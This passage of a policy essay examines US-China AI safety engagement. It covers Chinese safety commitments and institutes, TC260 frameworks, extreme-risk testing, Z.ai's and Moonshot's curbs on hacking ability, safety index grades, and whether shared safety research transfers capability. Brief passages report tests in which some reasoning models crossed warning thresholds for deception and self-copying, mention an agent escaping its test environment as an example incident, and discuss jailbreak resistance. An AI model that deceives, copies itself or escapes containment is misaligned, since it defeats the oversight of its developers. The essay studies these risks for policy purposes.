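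Their suspicion has some basis. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the talks in July 2026 by saying they show Americans where China is going with AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as asking whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good reply to American sceptics, since Washington would learn about Chinese risks even if China never changed its conduct, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to send diplomats who know little about the models.

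American sceptics worry that China will use safety talks to get better chips. Chinese officials spent part of the Geneva meeting objecting to export controls, and Xi made looser controls one of his main requests in September 2026. So far there is little sign that this has worked. Shortly before the New York meeting, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and Udinmwen reports that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. These disputes didn't stop the talks, which is mildly encouraging for people who want to keep safety separate from trade.

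Chinese analysts likewise doubt American reliability, fearing that Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement after China had accepted real limits. The two-year gap after Geneva supports this fear. Some also worry that a deal between two powers would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries.

The criticism that talks replace action is harder to answer. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", referring to AI, and that China agreed. He rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Leaders who hold these views can agree to a dialogue because it does not require them to do anything else.

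Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua replies that an incident channel is useful because it doesn't require trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, an early call could establish that nobody had ordered it. But the call only helps if someone answers, and after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

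## What Chinese AI developers have adopted

Chinese companies make most of the decisions about how to test and release their models, whatever the two governments agree. By late 2026 many of them had signed safety commitments much like Western ones, and two had delayed or weakened a model because it was good at hacking. But none of the three Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute grades had published a safety framework by June 2026, when the institute collected its evidence.

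### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance organised the commitments with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Seven months earlier, Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, had been the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, although its organisers had approached others.

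*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts, which contain many of the same promises, sometimes in identical words.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm | Included | Included |
| Openness about a model's abilities and limits | Included | Included |
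| Staff and structures responsible for safety | Included | Included |
| Red lines for severe risks, and what to do if a model crosses one | The main purpose | Not a focus |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
| Safety measures for open-source models | No specific promise | A specific promise |

The shared wording makes it very likely that the drafters worked from the Seoul text. Singer explains that Chinese policymakers often launch a domestic version of an international idea before they accept the original, because a policy lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. Acharya called this localisation.

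Localisation also removed the red lines, the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. A company can promise to test its models and describe their limits without having to hold any back, but a red line may force it to. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the Chinese commitments are therefore shallower than the Seoul ones, at least on paper. Singer suggests that red lines seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to revive the economy and was trying to live down its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

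The commitments have more official weight than a private pledge in California. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced recommendations and a "self-discipline" pledge that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might sign, and even comply, because it expects Beijing to make the promise law. Its motive would then be domestic, even if the text came from abroad.

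Company leaders have also begun to talk about safety in public. According to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both emphasized safety evaluation and responsible deployment when discussing artificial general intelligence.

### Whether the signatories kept their promises

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that compliance with the Seoul commitments is patchy worldwide, and that none of the Chinese signatories has fulfilled them. It also reports that organisers reissued the December commitments at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on extreme risks, and that DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

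An unsigned reader comment under the Elmgren and colleagues article calls it "highly misleading". The commenter says the July document was only the alliance's plan for future work, so naturally companies had not signed it yet. The commenter adds that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed, through CAICT, how they had carried out the original commitments in the seven months since signing them.

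These claims are mostly about different promises. The disclosures concern the Chinese commitments of December 2024, while the charge of non-compliance concerns the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish a framework with thresholds. A company could keep all its Chinese commitments without publishing such a framework. Z.ai signed both documents and still hadn't published a framework two years after Seoul, so the charge is true of at least Z.ai.

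The reply is more convincing about DeepSeek. If nobody had yet been asked to sign the July document, DeepSeek's absence from it doesn't show that the company was backing out. But a disclosure is weak evidence of what a company does when the company is describing its own work and the publisher is an institute that helped organise the pledge. It would be stronger evidence if the company named a test that a model had failed and described what it did next.

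### A safety institute built by people with foreign contacts

Foreign contact had a clearer effect on China's institutions. In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit, describing it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

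A few Chinese scientists had been worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In May 2023 some of the country's leading academics and their Western colleagues signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. That November Chinese delegates attended the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes.

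Several of these experts then wanted a Chinese counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in an exchange with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. In July the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks they meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute, and some put up websites claiming the title. Most of the main contenders eventually became part of a network, so the government did not have to choose among them.

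This is good evidence that contact spread an institution. The people who built the association can be traced through a series of foreign meetings, and they copied a form that had not existed before November 2023. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations. Selection explains part of the result, since the Chinese experts who went abroad were already worried about AI. But worry alone would not have led them to create this kind of body at this time, and the foreign institutes gave them an argument that worked at home, that China needed a place in international discussions.

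The association had little power. Elmgren and colleagues found that in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It had grown out of contact with foreigners, and its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British institute, it did not test models itself, and it could not make a company do so. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions.

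The group may still matter indirectly. Its leading members include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues see signs in a speech by Xi Jinping that the group is influencing the leadership. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is less hopeful, saying that academics debate AI governance intensely but have limited effect on policy. Premise 1, that contact reaches people who shape conduct, is therefore only partly secure here, because the experts have access to officials but it isn't clear how often officials act on what they hear.

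There is less evidence of adoption inside the companies. In August 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). The department grew out of a data team founded in 2023. Its known work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data, and there is no sign that its head can delay a release. Calling it a safety department, as some have, overstates what it does.

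### What "safety" covers in Chinese rules

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for protecting the political order. Singer and colleagues explain that early Chinese rules on AI were mainly about "content security", which means keeping AI output from undermining the Party-controlled information environment. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to run safety evaluations focused on politically sensitive content.

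A technical standard from February 2024 shows what such an evaluation involves. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial violations and harm to individuals. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of those it should. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the human rights group HRIC, describes the resulting political and ideological controls on generative AI as extensive.

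Outsiders can easily misread Chinese safety work. A company may employ hundreds of people in "safety" and run thousands of tests without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. Part of that work is censorship by the standards of a liberal democracy, and no supporter of engagement would want to claim credit for it. But China has a procedure for testing models before the public can use them, which the United States lacks at the federal level. Chinese officials could add a test for pathogen risks to that procedure.

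Chinese officials have moved in that direction, though so far mostly through guidance. A national standards committee, TC260, issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has updated it every year. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator.

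The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, and an appendix covers AI agents. Earlier, TC260 published a 90-page study of agents that identified 11 threats. Most were everyday problems such as leaked data, but the study also proposed ways for people to intervene in a running system, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

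Alongside these warnings, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first" task. The framework also isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told China Central Television that it serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies, according to interview excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The system of checks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators, according to an official researcher quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, an official from the internet regulator's data centre admitted that routine professional testing of models' guardrails, among other things, still needed to be put in place. The admission goes against the official's interest, so it is fairly good evidence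 that practice lags behind the framework.

Binding law has moved more slowly. Geopolitechs observes that the regulator has relied on yearly framework updates instead of rushing new rules. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but it creates no detailed duties for companies. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature's work plans for both 2025 and 2026 included a general AI law, but no official draft has appeared. One academic proposal would create a dedicated regulator and require licences for high-risk work.

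### Tests for extreme risks

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing extreme risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-copying. For each danger the lab set a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line, which no model should cross.

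No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-copying, although some reasoning models did not. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the lab could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

Part of the testing ran on Inspect, software that the British government's AI safety institute had written and released for anyone to use. Elmgren and colleagues note that Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to several of these dangers, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark remarked on how closely the new work resembled British and American testing. The use of Inspect makes it implausible that the lab developed its approach independently. But the lab could download Inspect without meeting anyone who wrote it, so this kind of spread requires little contact.

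The lab's framework shows that the know-how has reached China, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba uses it. The lab can embarrass a careless developer by testing its models, but it can't stop a release, and its yellow and red lines bind only developers that choose to accept them.

In late 2025 CAICT evaluated 15 coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. This finding is more credible than a company's account of itself because it is an unflattering result reported by a state institute. Around the same time CAICT ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes the industry's defences against AI risks as still exploratory and calls for a common plan of action.

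Concordia AI runs a platform that regularly tests leading models for dangerous abilities and safeguards and combines the results into risk indices. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. An August update reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

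A risk index can rise even as developers improve their safeguards, if their models also become more capable. Suppose a model blocks 80 percent of dangerous requests and could fully carry out 10 percent of them. If the two are independent, it gives dangerous help in 0.2 × 0.10 = 2 percent of cases. A successor that blocks 90 percent but could carry out 60 percent lets through half as many dangerous requests, yet gives dangerous help three times as often, in 0.1 × 0.60 = 6 percent of cases. Concordia AI had also launched a new version of its platform in July, so some of the rise in its index may come from the change in method.

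### Delaying a model, or making it weaker

Signing, hiring and testing cost a developer relatively little. Two decisions in the second half of 2026 cost more, and both concerned hacking.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

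Z.ai's temporary restriction looks like a shorter version of Anthropic's decision, four months earlier, to limit its Mythos model to a small group of partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for lasting access to their best hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the weights once they were public.

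A two-week delay is a real but small disadvantage in a market where models go out of date within months. It could also give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers got the same tool. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But the company had created much of the danger by training GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. A developer that strictly followed a norm of caution might not have trained it that way, or might have kept the weights private. The model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had been only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

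Moonshot instead gave up some of its model's hacking ability. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and the environments where it practised tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these limits, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still outperformed the previous Kimi model.

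Filtering suits an open-weight developer better than a delay because the protection remains after release. Anyone who wants the missing skill has to train it back in, which takes more data and effort than training a model to stop refusing. Moonshot also kept the model's general coding skills, which limited the commercial cost.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a relative standard, like the exceptions Western developers make for careless competitors. Whenever another company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release open weights that match it. If every developer followed this rule, none would extend the frontier, but if one ignored it, all the others would be free to catch up.

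Both decisions count as adoption in practice, and no published law required either one. But they are recent, and each covers only one model. A pattern over several releases, including one where a competitor stood to gain from the delay, would be much stronger evidence.

### Nine companies on one scale

The July 2026 AI Safety Index allows a comparison with Western companies. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey, with a cutoff of 3 June. Seven experts decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence and graded each company in each area against an absolute standard. The panel included Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, one of the people behind the China AI Safety and Development Association. Each company's overall score is the average of the panel's grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

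| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
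| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Mistral, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is. The Future of Life Institute also concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem.

Z.ai and Alibaba outranked xAI largely because of work that Chinese regulation already encourages. They did much better than xAI, and better than Meta, on current harms, which covers such things as safety benchmarks, watermarks and privacy. But xAI was slightly ahead of both in risk assessment and safety frameworks, the areas closest to the norms discussed here. The panel similarly found that the ratings of all three Chinese companies mostly reflected their regulatory environment. It called their deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

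Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, but they may still do safety work internally. The Index credits Z.ai with some meaningful ways of responding to incidents and managing risks from models it uses internally, and Alibaba with two layers of safety work, in its model team and its security team. Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the survey, so the panel had less chance to learn about unpublished work at the other two. The evidence predates GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Index doesn't grade Moonshot.

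Since the previous edition, Z.ai had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba had stayed at D-. These are small changes in a panel's judgement, and two new indicators on incidents and military use may explain some of them. But they don't support the idea that another half-year of international dialogue had made Chinese developers visibly more careful.

### Foreign influence and the other causes

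Foreign influence explains the form of much of what Chinese developers and institutions have adopted. The December 2024 commitments share wording with the Seoul text, the association copies the foreign institutes, and Shanghai AI Lab ran British software. Cases where foreign contact persuaded a company to make a sacrifice are harder to find.

Domestic regulation explains most of the routine testing. Companies evaluate political content because they can't legally offer a public chatbot in China otherwise. Regulation explains less of the testing for extreme risks, since the official frameworks that discuss those risks aren't binding.

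China's government has a strong motive to act against hacking because it threatens the country's own security. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft refers to possible attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. The published draft almost certainly did not cause Moonshot's decision, because the company must have filtered the training data well before then. Moonshot may have known what officials were planning, or the company and the officials may have been responding to the same events, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July.

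Foreign customers give Chinese developers reasons both to adopt safeguards and to avoid them. Open release has put Chinese models into products around the world, and that success discourages any safeguard that requires keeping weights private. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials in Beijing thought the danger tolerable, since they let developers publish the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. But a Chinese company that wants to keep its foreign users also has a reason to look responsible, particularly since the Trump administration appeared in August to be considering rules for open-source models, according to Axios.

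The models' growing abilities probably matter most. One speaker in the ChinaTalk discussion with Gewirtz and Sheehan attributed the change in Beijing's thinking mainly to advances in the technology, and then to groups within China that raised the issue and got some attention from the leadership. Z.ai and Moonshot took their costly steps only after their models had become good enough at hacking to be dangerous. Foreign contact could still have contributed through those domestic groups, many of whose members belong to international networks.

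The clearest sacrifices by Chinese companies concern hacking, which already threatens China's own networks. Concordia AI found that safety against loss of control was stagnating, even though Western participants in the dialogues have talked about that risk a great deal. This pattern fits self-interest better than persuasion, but it isn't decisive, because hacking is easier to test for and because Mythos, an American model, did much to alert everyone to the danger.

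Differences between companies are also suggestive. Z.ai and DeepSeek live under the same laws and saw the same incidents, but Z.ai signed in Seoul, answered the foreign survey and staged its release, while DeepSeek did not sign or answer the survey and received a lower score. Contact may have made Z.ai more careful, or Z.ai may have been more willing to make contact because it was already more careful. Moonshot complicates the pattern because it did not sign in Seoul either, yet it gave up more of its model's hacking ability than Z.ai did.

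## Whether shared AI safety research also transfers capability

Premise 5 of the argument for engagement is that if contact makes a rival developer more careful, the safety gained outweighs any capability the rival gains. Only capability beyond what the rival would have gained anyway counts. If a laboratory learns an unpublished training method at a workshop in March and would have discovered it alone by May, the contact let it use the method two months earlier. If the method was already in a public paper, the contact gave the laboratory almost nothing, however powerful the method is.

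The capability a rival gains from contact can be measured in time. Suppose the rival would reach the leader's present level in 30 weeks without the contact and in 28 weeks with it. If the leader learned nothing in return, its lead has shrunk by two weeks. If both sides moved forward by two weeks, the lead is unchanged, but more powerful systems arrive sooner, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

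There seems to be no published measurement of this price for any AI safety exchange. The available evidence is indirect.

### Four risks in four kinds of safety work

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in doing safety research with a geopolitical rival. Two are forms of capability transfer, since the research might advance AI everywhere or help the rival catch up. The work might also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

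They then assess four kinds of work for these risks. Verification mechanisms check claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures, including safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test a model's abilities and behaviour.

| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
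|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Little, on the same condition | Inspectors may see hardware or security systems | A back door could let a cheat appear to comply |
| Protocols | Little, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the subject | No direct access to systems, but a country may bend standards in its favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners could see it happening | A risk if it builds on national systems | The most exposed to misuse and tampering |
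| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | A risk if testers share ways to get the best performance from a model | Depends on the subject | Joint testing may require privileged access |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two.

Rivals can cooperate on verification with relatively little risk of transferring capability because they can agree beforehand on what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, limited how much detail the sensors could record. AI inspectors would be harder to restrict, since someone who enters a data centre to count chips may also notice how the owner guards the building. Rivals could develop the verification tools in public and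 pay anyone who finds a flaw, which would make back doors less likely.

Protocols carry little risk of transferring capability because they record what all the parties already know. For the same reason, a rival is unlikely to learn much from them about making its models safe. Writing one together could still create the shared expectation that a norm requires, but it would not give a developer the know-how to run a difficult test.

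Much of the risk of transferring capability through shared evaluations comes from the techniques testers use to find the most a model can do. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Testers use this instruction to look for hidden abilities, and some developers have built it into their products.

These ratings are judgements that Bucknall and colleagues based on historical examples and basic game theory. They did not measure how any exchange changed a model, and they left the benefits of each kind of work for later research. The risk also varies widely within each category. For example, a test for biased answers reveals little of military value, while a test for cyberattacks may reveal a lot. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites their work but lists certain risk evaluations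 as promising areas for cooperation, alongside verification and risk-management standards.

### Discussing rules or sharing techniques

RAND proposes avoiding most of the problem by keeping to non-technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting, where to set red lines, and what each country has learned from running a safety institute. It thinks the United States could gain more from these subjects than from technical ones, because China has more experience of regulating AI. When RAND made the proposal in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. RAND accepts that even non-technical advice might encourage a rival to take more risks, but such advice would be less likely to leak sensitive details.

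Sheehan, writing in July 2026, calls technical exchange "delicate but doable". He acknowledges that learning to test for an ability is sometimes very close to learning to build it. But he expects useful discoveries to come from both countries, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with limited computing power. An American government that refused to share its tests might therefore miss better Chinese ones later. If direct exchange proves too risky, he would discuss broad approaches to testing instead, which is close to what RAND recommends.

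They still differ on whether people can tell in advance which techniques mainly improve safety. Sheehan wants officials to monitor the balance closely, but research on interpretability suggests that could be difficult. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of AI models, largely so that people can check whether the models are safe. According to RAND, a few of their discoveries have led to new designs that made models more efficient without making them safer. Efficient designs are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls. A researcher sharing an early finding could hardly have predicted that it would help make models more efficient.

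RAND's rule is easier to apply, but it excludes much of the practical help that a developer might need. Sheehan's approach allows that help but depends on good judgement about each technique.

### Human feedback, dangerous skills and incident reports

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of a safety method that also improved the product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The small model followed instructions better, which made it both easier to control and more useful. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

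A rival that learned this method privately in 2020 would have gained a lot. Sharing it now would give a rival almost no advantage, because it is public and developers everywhere use it. Sharing the next method of this kind while it is still secret would help a rival much more.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it has a low "safety tax", meaning it requires little extra work and does little damage to a model's abilities. Its proposal, adding synthetic text to a model's training data, needs no new algorithm. If this argument is right, rivals will most readily adopt techniques that also make their models more capable. But rivals also have the strongest reason to look for those techniques themselves, so engaging with them may add little safety even when they adopt the techniques quickly.

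Some tests for dangerous skills are easier to reuse for training than others. A computer can often check whether a cyberattack worked, so a developer can let a model make thousands of attempts and train it on the successful ones. Biological tests are usually harder to reuse this way because checking a new procedure may require an expert or a laboratory. A developer that wants the dangerous skill can still use scores on either kind of test as a target.

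Sharing only part of a test can reduce the capability transferred. Software that runs tests reveals less than the questions, and the questions may reveal less than an expert's methods for getting answers from a model that would otherwise refuse. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early trials of secure testing environments, which keep the test data private. The basic methods are already widely known. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese laboratories acknowledge the Western practice of defining and testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it. Explaining the general idea to them again would therefore transfer little capability, but it might not improve safety much.

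Incident reporting is safer still, because a developer can report that an agent escaped from its test environment, and how, without explaining how it trained the agent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals start by agreeing on what counts as an incident, how serious one must be before a developer reports it, and who should receive which details. Reports can still carry a small risk. One that describes an unrepaired software flaw could help an attacker, and a rival that reads about an unexpected ability learns that the ability is possible.

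### Do safer models also score as more capable?

If improving a model's safety always made it more capable, every exchange about safety would transfer capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety and capability were related in the models of the time. They scored the capability of 26 chat models by combining results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score explained about 71 percent of that variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test.

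A correlation of +100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. In every row below, a positive figure means that more capable models scored as safer.

| What the safety test measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical considerations | +82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | +81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (two tests) | +79% and +62% |
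| Resisting jailbreaks (three methods) | −28% to −43% |
| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of about 82 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a general improvement as progress on safety.

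A strong positive correlation between capability and scores on a safety test suggests that a rival will improve on that test anyway as its models become more capable. Helping it improve sooner adds little lasting safety and may amount to helping with capability. Work on jailbreaks or flattery looks better to share, because those problems persisted as models improved. Capability transfer also matters for safety because, in the figures for hazardous knowledge, the more capable models had more knowledge that could help an attacker.

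However, these correlations are across different models. They don't show the effect of applying one particular safety technique, which determines how much capability a developer would transfer to rivals by sharing it. A method of resisting jailbreaks could still contain an insight that helps train a stronger model.

Later studies qualify this evidence but do not overturn it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability tests than with one another. Refusal was an exception, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This makes refusal look like a separate trait, though a rival that trains its models to refuse more may make its product more frustrating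 to use.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were both highly capable, but Gemini was among the models most likely to choose dangerous actions, while Claude was much less likely to choose them. This suggests a developer can change how a model behaves without making it much more capable.

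All these figures depend on which models and measures researchers choose. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' ability to recognise harmless behaviour with their refusal to carry out harmful tasks. There seemed to be a strong trade-off with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished with 18 (+0.02). An official who wants to know whether a technique is safe to share would learn more from applying it to one model and measuring safety and capability before and after.

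### How else rivals gain capability

A safety exchange is only one of many ways for a rival to learn, and several of the others are probably much larger.

Researchers have published many of the ideas behind modern AI, including the design most language models are based on. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, though Americans still write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

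Microsoft Research Asia shows how much a long-term research partnership can transfer. Bill Gates set up the laboratory in China in 1998 under Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. This makes it possible to train networks with many more layers, and most large language models now use the idea.

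Microsoft gained Chinese talent, China gained experienced researchers, and anyone could read the paper. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in 2016, while other members of the team went to Chinese companies. Microsoft's laboratory was a research business and had nothing to do with spreading safety norms, so it falls outside engagement as defined here. But both it and the nuclear laboratory exchanges suggest that working together every day for years transfers far more than occasional dialogue does.

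Staff who change jobs carry tacit knowledge with them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list people returning to China, along with espionage, among the ways Chinese developers gain American know-how. Job changes probably spread even more know-how within the United States. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so engineers can leave one San Francisco laboratory for another and take years of experience with them.

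Open-weight models let a rival study and adapt a whole system. Meta's Llama models helped many developers get started, and 01.AI used Llama's design for its first model in 2023. American companies can now learn from Chinese open-weight models in the same way.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is the channel that most worries American officials. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from.

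SCSP, a Washington think tank, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, including 28.8 million to Alibaba over about six weeks in 2026. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

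It is harder to establish how much capability the Chinese companies gained. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out months after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. Most of the narrowing came before or near the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, so distillation is unlikely to be the main explanation. SCSP warns that the index cannot show whether gains came from copying or from the Chinese companies' own engineering.

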